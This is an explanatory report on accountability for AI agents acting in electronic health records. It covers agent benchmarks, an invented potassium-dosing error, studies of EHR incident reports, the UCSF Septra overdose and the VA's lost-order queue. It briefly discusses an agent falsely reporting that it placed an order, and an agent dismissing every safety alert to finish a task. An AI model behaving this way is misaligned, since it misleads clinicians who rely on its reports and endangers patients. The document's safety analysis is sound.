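# Accountability when an AI agent takes a wrong action in a patient's electronic record

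## How software agents act in patient records, and what accountability requires

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that a hospital or practice uses to keep patients' records and to order tests, drugs and referrals. AI agents now work in EHRs too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by reading from and writing to other software, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person. Halamka and Cerrato write in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare* that agents act on the outputs of language models. An agent in an EHR might follow a one-sentence instruction by looking up a laboratory result, calculating a dose from it and preparing the prescription.

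An AI agent will sometimes take a wrong action in a patient's record. A wrong action is a change or omission that a competent clinician with the same information would not have made. Accountability means that someone notices the error, traces it to its source and reports it to people who can prevent the next one, and that a person or firm answers for it. Hospitals, regulators and courts worked out how to do this for people who enter orders into a computer, but it is unclear how much of that applies when software enters them.

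### What happens after someone enters an order

Before EHRs, a patient's history mostly stayed in the building where it was written. The teaching text *Healthcare · The Future of Medicine* describes doctors prescribing without knowing what a patient already took elsewhere, and allergies on file at one hospital but unknown at the next. EHRs brought diagnoses, drug lists, allergies, results and notes together on one screen. Epic, the largest US vendor, has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). By Epic's own count, more than 325 million patients have a record in its software.

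Clinicians also use an EHR to start care by entering orders, which are instructions for a drug, a laboratory test or a referral. To order a drug, a doctor on a ward opens the patient's chart, selects the drug, enters the dose, route and timing, and signs. The software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs and against the usual dose limits, and may show an alert. A pharmacist then checks the order against the chart and releases the drug. A nurse gives it to the patient, in many hospitals after scanning the patient's wristband and the package.

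A drug order on a ward goes through several people before the patient receives the drug, but other orders go through fewer. A referral may be only a new line in another clinic's queue, and if the line never appears, nobody in that clinic has reason to look for it.

When someone or something other than the clinician prepares an order, signing it becomes a separate step. Sign-off is a clinician's approval of a drafted order or note, which then takes effect under that clinician's name. The practice is older than AI, since junior doctors and nurses have long queued up orders for a senior colleague to sign.

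### Calls to the server, or clicks on the screen

An agent can read and write a patient's record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface that programs use for health record data. The major commercial vendors support it. A program sends the EHR's server a GET request to read data and a POST request to create it. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of test tasks in a simulated EHR, agents use GET requests to fetch laboratory results, diagnoses, past orders and clinical notes, and POST requests to create drug and test orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

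*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how an agent works in a patient record. The team built a simulated hospital record with 100 de-identified patients, and two physicians wrote 300 tasks for agents to carry out in it. The agent has nine functions, six that search the record and three that add to it. It works in up to eight rounds, and in each one it sends a GET request, sends a POST request or finishes. An intermediate program, the orchestrator, passes messages between the company that runs the language model, the record server and the clinician. The agent's instructions combine a request from the clinician, such as "check this patient's potassium and replace it if low", with context from the hospital's EHR administrators, such as the local drug codes and the dosing rule.

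The server receives a short structured message with fields for the patient's number, the drug's code, the dose and the unit. A message with the wrong dose is just as well-formed as one with the right dose.

An agent can instead operate the screens as a person would. In *MedUIGym* (2026), a training and test environment, the agent receives a screenshot of an EHR, moves the mouse or types, and gets a new screenshot. It can search for patients, review charts, enter orders and write documentation, and it can go back to correct an incomplete order. This approach lets agents use more systems, since much of the software around a medical practice has no interface for other programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes one test in which agents pursue insurance approvals, appeals and equipment orders across an EHR, insurers' websites and a fax system.

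The two routes leave different traces. A program that calls the FHIR interface presents an access token, which the hospital can issue to the program itself or to the program on behalf of a signed-in clinician. An agent that works through the record's screens needs a login, and unless the hospital has given it its own account, its actions are logged under the name of the staff member whose login it uses. A FHIR order is also easier to check in transit, because a second program can read the dose field before the server accepts the order.

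### How much current products do on their own

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centers, makes the important distinction between a system that suggests a course of action and one that executes it while a human "nominally supervises" but does not approve each step. Dinc and Ardic make the same distinction in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* and want explicit human approval for any high-impact action. Products on the market in 2026 include both kinds, though for orders they mostly suggest rather than execute.

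In the most cautious deployments, agents read the record and write summaries. Epic sells Agent Factory, a platform that lets hospitals build agents without writing code, and two early users publicly described their agents in July 2026. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes "autonomous agents handling inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart prep" at Advocate Health. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) gives a fuller description of a more modest role, in which the pharmacy agent summarizes a patient's history, drugs and progress notes for the pharmacist who verifies drug orders. At ECU Health in North Carolina, agents summarize charts for nurses who arrange transfers and for the teams that plan discharges. ECU reports no hallucinations from its transfer agent since launch, but HLTH's article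 doesn't explain how anyone checked for them.

"Autonomous" here seems to mean that the agent produces the summary without being asked. The agent does not order anything, but it is part of one of the checks on orders. A pharmacist who relies on a summary that omits a kidney problem may approve a drug they would have rejected after reading the full chart.

Other agents draft orders for a physician to review and approve. In February 2026, Oracle, which owns another large EHR, added order creation to its Clinical AI Agent (Oracle, 2026). The agent listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. It completes the orders using the patient's earlier orders, the physician's list of favorites and the organization's preferences, and HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated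 Order Creation Features* (2026) reports that it also proposes dosages. A physician who approves a draft may therefore be signing for details that nobody in the room said.

UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, limits its AI agents to administration, scheduling and billing and gives them no access to ordering. Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, told Becker's Hospital Review (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Kill switches, guardrails*, 2026) that AI can recommend and "prebuild" orders but that a clinician must click "accept". UCHealth also keeps full audit logs and has a switch that stops an agent immediately. Zane attributed the limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do, and said that humans sign every order and note "for now". If he is right, the limit could change without further technical progress.

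In the autumn of 2026, vendors were expanding what agents can do. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes Heidi II, which works across the four to six programs that an outpatient practice typically uses, including the EHR, by operating their screens. Practices can save a task as a "routine" that runs on a schedule across a whole list of patients, for instance to flag overdue tests. The agent still presents its drafts for sign-off, but the clinician now receives them in bulk. On October 21, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported that Epic's agents, and those that hospitals build with Agent Factory, can now perform tasks in other companies' software. A day earlier, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Epic was interested in using agents for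 the visits themselves to cut appointment delays.

Some agents already act without approval of each step, mostly where a mistake would waste time rather than harm a patient. At Yale New Haven Health, an agent answers and closes IT help desk requests. The health system will let administrative agents run alone, with periodic audits, once they pass its benchmarks. Advocate has automated parts of its infusion scheduling and patient messaging. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals goes further.

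It is still hard to establish how common all this is. The consultants McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, put the share of health systems that have deployed agentic AI at 3%, while Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some form. Much of that gap comes from differing definitions. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinicians in the US and found no agreement on what "agentic" meant. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". The interviews ran from August to December 2025, before Oracle's agent drafted orders. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain describes a more recent shift in which the moments where a human has to step in are becoming "fewer and fewer".

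### A potassium order that goes wrong

Consider an invented patient on a hospital ward. The heart needs the potassium in the blood to stay within narrow limits, and too much can stop it. This patient's level is 3.3 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L), a little under the hospital's threshold of 3.5. A doctor asks an agent to check the level and replace potassium if it is low. The hospital's protocol, which follows one in MedAgentBench, gives 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold:

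(3.5 − 3.3) ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 20 mEq

The agent orders 200.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests whether automatic reviewers notice errors of this kind when they are planted in correct agent runs. On the study's four-step scale of potential harm, a tenfold overdose of potassium belongs to the top level, which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining intervention and death. The levels follow fixed rules, and no clinicians have reviewed them. Two other errors from the study are useful variants. In one, the agent orders the correct dose, 20 mEq, for the wrong patient. In the other, a false completion, the agent reports that it has placed the order when it has not.

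The overdose is the most dangerous of these errors and probably the easiest to stop, since 200 mEq looks wrong to anyone who knows the drug, and a dose-limit alert may fire before a pharmacist sees the order. A 20 mEq order in the wrong patient's chart looks ordinary. To catch it, the pharmacist would have to look up the second patient's potassium and ask why someone with a normal level needs more. Meanwhile, the first patient goes untreated. After a false completion, there is no order for the pharmacist to question, so the error may surface only if someone asks why the patient's potassium is still low.

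### Four tasks of accountability

An error must first be caught, which is harder when an agent has taken many steps. A doctor who types 200 by hand sees the number being entered, but one who signs an agent's draft sees it only after the agent has picked the patient, read a result, applied a protocol and filled in a form, and any of these steps could be wrong. Combining several agents can make errors more common. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems in which agents that rarely made things up when tested alone did so at rates approaching 14% once developers joined them in a pipeline, because earlier agents' errors led later ones to fabricate information.

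Then someone has to attribute the error by establishing what went wrong and in whose part of the system. Suppose a nurse stops the 200 mEq order and the hospital investigates. The language model may have made an arithmetic error. An administrator may have typed 100 instead of 10 into the protocol, in which case the agent did as instructed. Or the software between the model and the record may have dropped the decimal point, turning "20.0" into "200". Each of these errors produces the same order but points to a different organization, because one firm supplies the model, a second (or the hospital itself, with a tool such as Agent Factory) configures the agent, and the clinicians who use it may work for a third.

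The record may not show whether the agent or the doctor took an action. An audit log, the EHR's automatic list of who viewed or changed what and when, names the doctor if the agent worked through the doctor's login or the doctor signed its draft. Regulation and design determine how much more a log must contain. Running the task again may not settle the question either. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a multi-agent system, when asked which clinical trials one patient could join, sometimes listed four and sometimes none. The agent may also have changed since the event. Heidi II adapts to each clinician's edits, and James Hennessy, a lawyer, warns in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that an agent approved in January might operate quite differently by July.

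Better design can fix some of this. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can choose only from a predefined set of options. At each stage, the agent stores the evidence it had and the probability it gave each option, so reviewers can retrace a missed diagnosis step by step. Its developers have so far evaluated it only on past cases.

Error reporting depends on attribution. Staff report an error when they recognize it as one and know whom to tell. When a nurse stops a 200 mEq dose, the error is a near miss, meaning it was caught before it reached the patient, and the quickest response is to have the order corrected and carry on. If the log shows a doctor's signature, any report will probably describe a prescribing mistake by a doctor. The firm that supplied the model may then never hear of the error, though the same fault could be occurring in other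 hospitals that use the model, each of which would see only its own cases.

Last, someone has to answer for the harm by explaining it to the patient, paying for it if the law requires, and facing discipline where that is due. The American Medical Association has proposed that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility, and *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* bases each party's share on what it can know and control. But in practice, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found, developers called their systems mere tools, hospitals pointed to the vendors' promises, and clinicians were liable whatever they did with the advice. Kathy Azeez-Narain, chief digital officer of Hoag Health System in California, told Becker's that once a tool influences a care decision, "the physician owns that outcome". Hennessy sees too little case law to predict how courts will rule, but notes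 that physicians remain answerable to state licensing boards regardless.

That rule at least identifies someone to hold accountable, and it is somewhat fair for the overdose, since the physician could have read the dose before signing. It is less fair for the wrong-patient order if the draft showed a plausible dose and no sign that the agent had opened the wrong chart. In the false completion, the physician signed nothing. The log may show when the agent read the patient's potassium, but it contains no later entry that could be attributed to anyone.

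## What hospital incident reports show about errors made through record systems

Clinicians made dangerous ordering errors long before AI agents could. HSIB, a body that investigated safety incidents in England's health service, examined the case of a girl who received several doses of a medicine, each ten times the intended amount, during one hospital stay. Hospitals ask staff to report such events, and researchers have searched the reports for errors that record software helped to cause. The main searches cover years before AI agents reached hospitals, but they show where orders in an EHR tend to go wrong and how easily the software's part in an error is left out of the account.

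### Searching the reports for software problems

A usability problem is a feature of the software's design or display that makes user errors more likely. Jessica Howe, Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital group in Maryland and Washington, D.C., looked for such problems in *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (2018). They started with 1.735 million safety reports made from 2013 to 2016 at 571 facilities in Pennsylvania and one large hospital system outside the state. Staff, mostly nurses, filed the reports voluntarily, according to PSQH's *Study*.

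The team kept the 1,956 reports that named one of the five largest EHR vendors or its product and described harm to a patient (WBUR, 2018). In 557 of them, the writer also explicitly suggested that the software's usability contributed. Of these 557, 80 described temporary harm, seven described harm that may have been permanent, and two described a possible death.

Data entry accounted for 27% of the 557 reports and alerts for 22%, according to ECRI's *EHR Usability May Contribute to Patient Harm; Further Research Warranted* (2018). MedStar Health's *MedStar Research Team Links Electronic Health Record (EHR) Usability Issues* (2018) describes several cases. In one, a physician entered drug orders for a patient recovering from surgery, then left the hospital. The orders looked complete but never became active, and the nurses wondered whether someone had stopped them. In another, a physician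 wanted a blood thinner to start on October 1, but the EHR defaulted to October 2, and the physician noticed only after the order had gone through. In a third, an EHR gave no warning about a drug although the patient's allergy was in the record.

The 557 reports make up 0.03% of the total, but researchers who started from a narrower set of reports found a much higher share. Ratwani and another team analyzed 9,000 reports, all likely to involve the EHR, about children at three health care institutions from 2012 to 2017. *Electronic Health Records in Specialized Pediatric Palliative Care* summarizes the results: 3,243 reports (36%) described a usability problem together with a medication event, and 609 of those events may have harmed the patient. Wrong doses were the most common medication error. The most common usability problems concerned the visual display and the system's feedback to users.

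According to *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles*, Adams and colleagues reviewed 2,700 reports by hand and linked 1,508 of them (56%) to a medication error involving health IT. They traced 1,468 of these to usability problems.

Much of the difference between 0.03% and 56% comes from how each team chose its reports. Howe's team searched reports of every kind of safety event and kept only those that included a vendor's name and an explicit complaint about the software. Ratwani's team started with reports that probably involved the EHR.

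### What the reports leave out

These shares are not error rates, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of orders that staff entered, and a reporting system contains only the events that someone reported. If reports double in a year, the reason may be that the hospital has become more dangerous or that staff are more willing to report.

Voluntary reports are also more likely to describe errors that the reporter could see. A nurse may notice an unusual dose arriving on the ward without seeing the screen where the doctor chose it, and nobody at the bedside sees that a referral never reached another clinic. Reports can be too vague to show what caused an error. A reader cannot tell from "wrong dose ordered, physician notified" whether the doctor misjudged the dose or the software changed the unit.

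The software appears in an incident report only if the writer thinks of it as a cause. A doctor who picks the wrong line from a menu may well blame themselves, and the vendor may blame the doctor too. Kendall Rogers, who chaired the Society of Hospital Medicine's IT committee, said in The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* that vendors often attribute problems to a lack of training. When a vendor does this repeatedly, Rogers expects to find a design fault that the vendor could fix.

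An analysis of serious events partly supports Rogers. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, examined 120 events related to health IT from January 2010 to June 2013 in which a patient died, suffered serious injury or was at risk of it. In 80% of them, it found problems with the human-computer interface, workflow and communication, or the design and data behind clinical content and decision support. But the Commission selected the events because health IT was involved, so the 80% doesn't show how common such events are.

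The reports can also overstate the software's role, because a clinician can blame the software for their own mistake. Howe's team relied on what the reports said, and claimed only that usability problems were associated with possible harm. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* surveyed Swiss physicians instead. A survey can reach people who never file a report, but it depends on what they notice and remember.

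Agents make this kind of search harder. Howe's method finds a report only if the writer named the product. Similarly, a search for the word "AI" would miss reports about an agent's order if the order seemed to come from the doctor who signed it. The hospital itself would have to add the agent's involvement to the report, for instance by attaching the order's history.

### Entering dangerous orders on purpose

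Testers can close some of these gaps by entering known errors and counting how many the software catches. The Leapfrog Group, a US organization that publishes hospital safety results, includes such a test in its annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the test results of 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018.

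In the test, a hospital loads invented patients into its own EHR, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician orders drugs for them and records whether the software warns, blocks the order or does nothing. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also contains harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on those, since software that warned about everything would otherwise get full marks.

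The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without the right warning. Scores depended heavily on how much of the chart the software had to check. In 2018, the average was 98.4% for drugs to which the patient had a recorded allergy, but only 33.2% for drugs that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis.

Classen and colleagues divide the checks into basic ones, such as limits on a single dose, and advanced ones, such as checking a drug against laboratory results. In 2018, hospitals averaged 85.6% on the basic checks and 46.1% on the advanced ones. Of the invented potassium errors, a basic check should stop the 200 mEq overdose, but only an advanced check could stop the 20 mEq order for the wrong patient.

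A hospital's vendor predicts little about its score. Vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in scores, and each of the nine leading vendors had at least one hospital with a perfect score. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* reports that one supplier's drug-alert product scored 94% on the Leapfrog test with every feature enabled. Hospitals decide which alerts to switch on and how to adapt them, which probably explains much of the shortfall in their scores. To find out why no alert appeared, an investigator therefore needs to examine the hospital's settings on that day as well as the vendor's product.

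Hospitals volunteer for the Leapfrog survey, and Classen and colleagues suspect that those more interested in safety are more likely to take part. If so, hospitals nationally perform worse than the survey results suggest. The scores seem to matter for patients. The team cites a 2013 study of many hospitals in which each 5% increase in the score went with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions.

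### Alerts that nobody reads

A hospital passes an item on the Leapfrog test when the right alert appears, even though busy doctors often don't read alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because most of them are trivial, and it is hard to attribute to carelessness. At one large academic medical center in the review, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four worth reading. The center withdrew the system and brought it back with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

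### How a boy received 38½ tablets

In 2013, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times his dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician and author of a patient safety textbook, interviewed the staff involved and made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. In the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he traces the order from the doctor to the patient and counts five or six chances to stop the overdose.

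The boy had a rare genetic condition that led to repeated infections, and at home he took one tablet of Septra twice a day. He had come in for a colonoscopy. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that a pharmacist told the resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would come to 160 mg, or one tablet. She typed 160. The unit beside the number was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the EHR multiplied it by the boy's weight. The accounts of the case don't mention his weight, but the number of tablets implies about 38.5 kg:

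160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The accounts differ on why the unit was wrong. Salber writes that the EHR defaulted to the last unit used, the one in the resident's original order. Zablocki (2016), in *Understand How Digital Medicine Is Changing Health Care*, writes that the system used weight-based doses for children without clearly showing it. The Hospitalist attributes the overdose to "one wrong number", but only the unit was wrong. Salber also writes that the mistake entered the record during a correction that a safety check had prompted.

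An alert then appeared, and the resident dismissed it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the system could not distinguish serious errors from minor ones, so a warning about a 39-fold overdose did not stand out from trivial warnings.

The pharmacist also dismissed an alert. According to Wachter, the pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists and got alerts on almost every other drug. Wachter's interviewer recalled from the book that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and thought the dose was part of a research protocol.

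Before UCSF automated its pharmacy, a technician would have filled the order for 38½ tablets from a large jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway through and asked the pharmacist what was going on. The amount would look absurd to someone pouring out the tablets, but it was harder to notice as a number in an order. UCSF had replaced the technician's step with a $7 million robot, which collected the tablets without stopping.

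The nurse did have doubts. *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (The World, 2016) reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward that night. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She wondered whether the boy was in a study, since UCSF often gives unusual drugs. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she still had the barcode check to come.

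She scanned the first tablet, and the system showed that 38 more were needed. A barcode scan compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order in the record, so it can catch the wrong drug or a missing tablet but not a wrong order. Here it made the nurse more confident in a wrong order. The boy swallowed the tablets. Salber writes that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He later felt anxious, confused and numb all over, and about six hours after the dose he had a seizure and stopped breathing. The hospital's emergency team revived him, and he spent about an extra week in intensive care.

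Safety specialists often compare a hospital's checks to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that harm occurs only when the holes line up. Layered checks protect patients best when they are independent, and at UCSF they weren't. The pharmacist trusted the resident, the nurse trusted both of them, and the robot and the scanner worked from the order that the resident and pharmacist had approved. The order looked well checked by the time the tablets reached the ward, but nobody after the resident had recalculated the dose.

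UCSF fired nobody and let Wachter write about the case, and the staff and the family agreed to talk to him. He sees such errors mainly as failures of the system, but he thinks the patient safety movement has taken this view too far. He would hold people accountable for ignoring a reasonable rule, as in a hospital where staff clean their hands only half the time despite a gel dispenser every three feet. It is harder to decide whether to hold the resident accountable for dismissing the alert, because the warning turned out to be vital but everyone around her had learned to ignore the system's warnings.

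If a nurse had filed a routine report, the nurse might have written that a doctor ordered 160 mg/kg instead of 160 mg and that the patient had a seizure. Howe's search would have missed that report because it didn't name a vendor or mention the screen. Wachter could explain the overdose because he interviewed the people involved and looked at how they worked. He still says, in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), that patients are "far safer with computers than without them".

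### What an agent would change

If an agent had received the resident's task and worked through the screen, it would have typed 160 into the same box, with the same unit beside it. It might have read the unit in its screenshot, but the resident could have read it too. Through FHIR, the agent would have filled in the unit itself, so a leftover screen setting could not have changed the dose. The agent could still have sent the wrong unit, but a second program could have converted the dose into tablets and compared it with what the boy took at home before the server accepted the order.

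Dates raise the same issue. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a pharmacist who changed an antibiotic's default start time to avoid a four-hour delay. The computer then moved the start from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the delay grew to 25 hours. A screen agent would face the same default and would have to notice that the date had changed after it entered the time. A FHIR agent can send the full date and time, though the hospital's software may still fill in anything the agent leaves blank.

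Neither route protects against bad information already in the record. Bokser (2013), in *A Weighty Mistake*, uses the case of a 17-month-old girl to discuss dosing errors involving a child's weight, and warns that computerized ordering can make staff complacent. An agent that reads a wrong weight from the chart will order the wrong dose even though its arithmetic is correct.

AI agents can also make wrong-patient errors. An agent working on a screen can click the wrong row in a list of search results. An agent working through FHIR can send the number of a patient whose chart it read earlier in the task, and a person is less likely to notice a wrong number than a wrong name or photograph. Barcode scanning doesn't catch either error, because the nurse goes to the patient whose chart contains the order and scans that patient's wristband, so everything matches.

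Ignored alerts are the most likely of these errors to become less common with an agent. An agent doesn't get tired and could give the 48th alert of an admission as much attention as the first. But it might instead dismiss every alert to finish its task. Which it does will depend on its training and instructions. If the agent only drafts the order, the alerts may appear when the doctor signs, and the doctor will be as tired of them as before.

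An agent that uses FHIR may never receive an alert that the hospital's software generates only on the ordering screen. In the Leapfrog test, a clinician enters the orders by hand in the hospital's usual ordering software, so a good score is not evidence that the same warnings would stop an order sent through FHIR. A hospital that wants agents to order drugs through FHIR should also send the test's dangerous orders that way and check whether the warnings stop them.

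Better alerts would help both doctors and agents. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. At two academic medical centers in Boston, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, a rate that gives doctors a reason to keep reading them.

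False completion has a precedent in the surgical patient's orders, which looked complete but never became active. The nurses could see those orders on their screens, and something about them seemed wrong. After an agent's false completion, nurses would have nothing on screen to alert them.

The newer problem is how far one mistake can spread. The resident's wrong unit harmed one boy, but a wrong unit in an agent's instructions could affect every child whose orders depend on them. In KFF's *AI* (2026), an interview about AI in medicine, Wachter says that the technology can "scale errors very effectively". Repetition might make the fault easier to find, because the same odd dose would appear in many charts, but someone would have to compare them.

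Finding and fixing a fault once may not be enough either. Wachter, who chaired UCSF's patient safety committee for years, says in the same interview that the committee put fixes in place after a bad error but did not often check a year later whether they still worked. A fix to an agent's instructions may fail within a year if an update changes the underlying model.

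## Lost medical orders at US veterans' hospitals

At the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, thousands of orders never reached the staff who should have acted on them. On October 24, 2020, the center became the first Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital to use a new EHR from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. No AI agent was involved, but doctors were in the same position as when an agent falsely reports that it has completed a task, because they saw confirmation of orders that nobody was going to carry out.

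The fullest account of the lost orders is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG).

### How an order went missing

To book a follow-up visit, a doctor entered an order and picked the clinic from a drop-down list. The order would reach the clinic only if Cerner had linked, or "mapped", that kind of order to that location in the software. The list also offered locations that Cerner had not mapped. If the doctor picked one of those, the following happened:

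1. The EHR accepted the doctor's signature and showed the order as successfully placed.
2. It found no match for the location and moved the order to a holding list called the unknown queue, without alerting the doctor.
3. The clinic received nothing, so its schedulers never called the patient.
4. The order stayed in the queue, which hospital staff couldn't open. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily list of its contents, and they then canceled and re-entered each order.

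A leader in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the branch of VA that runs its hospitals, compared this to a post office that hides undeliverable letters behind a bush. VistA, the EHR that VA was replacing, had handled the same problem more safely by alerting the doctor to an invalid order and blocking the signature.

Between October 2020 and June 2021, the new EHR failed to deliver 11,043 orders, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as follow-up appointments, electrocardiograms and referrals. Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, objected to the total, arguing that the radiology orders came from walk-in patients and had never gone unfilled. VA OIG kept them in the count because radiology staff had to deal with each one. If Remy was right, the number of orders that nobody acted on was closer to 2,500.

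### How VA found the harm

Patients were the first to notice that orders were missing. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician filed a trouble ticket because patients were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's service desk investigated the next day and found more than 2,000 lost orders, which staff had retyped from the old EHR during the switch.

Finding out whether anyone had been hurt took much longer. In May 2021, VHA sent a patient safety team to Spokane. The team listed 60 concerns about the EHR and ranked the unknown queue among the three most dangerous. VHA rated the problem as major in severity, high in frequency and very difficult to detect. In June, clinicians began working back through the queue to check whether staff had acted on each order and whether the delay had harmed the patient.

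The initial review covered 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians. It took more than 400 hours, and physicians spent almost 56 more hours on a second review of some of the orders. Hospital staff then needed an estimated 597 hours to do their own review and carry out the orders. The total was about 50 minutes per order. The reviewers identified 149 adverse events.

| Grade of harm | VHA's definition | Events | Example |
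|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent decrease in the body's functioning or disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | A patient at risk of suicide had no follow-up visit and later needed psychiatric admission |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never received compression stockings and went to urgent care |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for a clinic appointment |

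The patient in the first row was a homeless veteran in their 60s with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called the Veterans Crisis Line from a park, suicidal and with a plan. The responder sent emergency services, and a hospital outside VA admitted the patient.

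The figure of 149 counts events of harm, although accounts of the case often give it as the number of harmed patients. Deputy Inspector General David Case, for instance, told a House subcommittee that the queue had harmed nearly 150 veterans (Case (2022), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*). The two numbers can differ because a patient could have several orders in the queue (one had 29). The figure also covers only the orders that VHA reviewed, and the inspectors did not independently verify VHA's data.

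The grades are also rough. The diabetic patient's case was graded "minor", but by April 2022, before the delayed appointment took place, doctors had diagnosed chronic kidney disease caused by the diabetes. The delay may have had nothing to do with the disease, but the grade is questionable while that remains unknown.

Unlike the searches of incident reports, this search started from a list of orders, whether or not anyone had complained, so the reviewers could calculate a rate. They found about 12 adverse events per 100 orders reviewed.

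Reviewing one queue for lost orders misses any that went elsewhere. The Spokesman-Review's *Charlie Bourg was on the lookout for veterans harmed* describes how Bourg, a patient in Spokane, had a blood test in December 2020 that suggested prostate cancer. A urology clinician ordered an appointment, but the EHR sent the order to a scheduling queue in primary care and left the field for the ordering clinician blank. Nobody scheduled the visit. Bourg's primary care clinician noticed in April 2021 and requested the appointment again. Urology's scheduler then picked May 5, but the EHR changed the date to September 21. The cancer had spread by the following spring.

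The hospital's director wrote to a senator that a "system defect" had caused the misrouting. Oracle said its EHR had nothing to do with Bourg's care.

VA widened its search in October 2022, when it wrote to about 41,500 veterans whose drugs, appointments, referrals or test results the EHR might have delayed. Shereef Elnahal, who ran VHA, described them as people caught up in "commands not getting where they need to go", according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA postpones rollout of computer system tested in Spokane until mid-2023*. The letter asked them to check that their prescriptions were right and their appointments booked, so VA was still relying partly on patients to find lost orders two years after the first patients asked about their scans.

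### Who knew about the queue

Cerner knew the queue existed. Its customers had been discussing problems with it on a company help forum since 2014, and a Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client has one. A Cerner vice president, whom the company's lawyers had put forward as its expert on the queue, knew of no time before the launch when Cerner had told VA's modernization office about it.

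After VA OIG circulated a draft of its findings, Cerner produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both said they had not known of it. The document cited an email as proof, but VA's modernization office could not supply the email when the inspectors asked. Remy sided with Cerner and said that the two organizations had developed the queue together, citing minutes from January 2020 and a workshop in Kansas City that VHA staff attended. VA OIG concluded that Cerner had given VA nothing it could act on. Even if someone mentioned the queue at a workshop, the doctors who signed orders in Spokane and the schedulers who waited for them didn't know to look for it.

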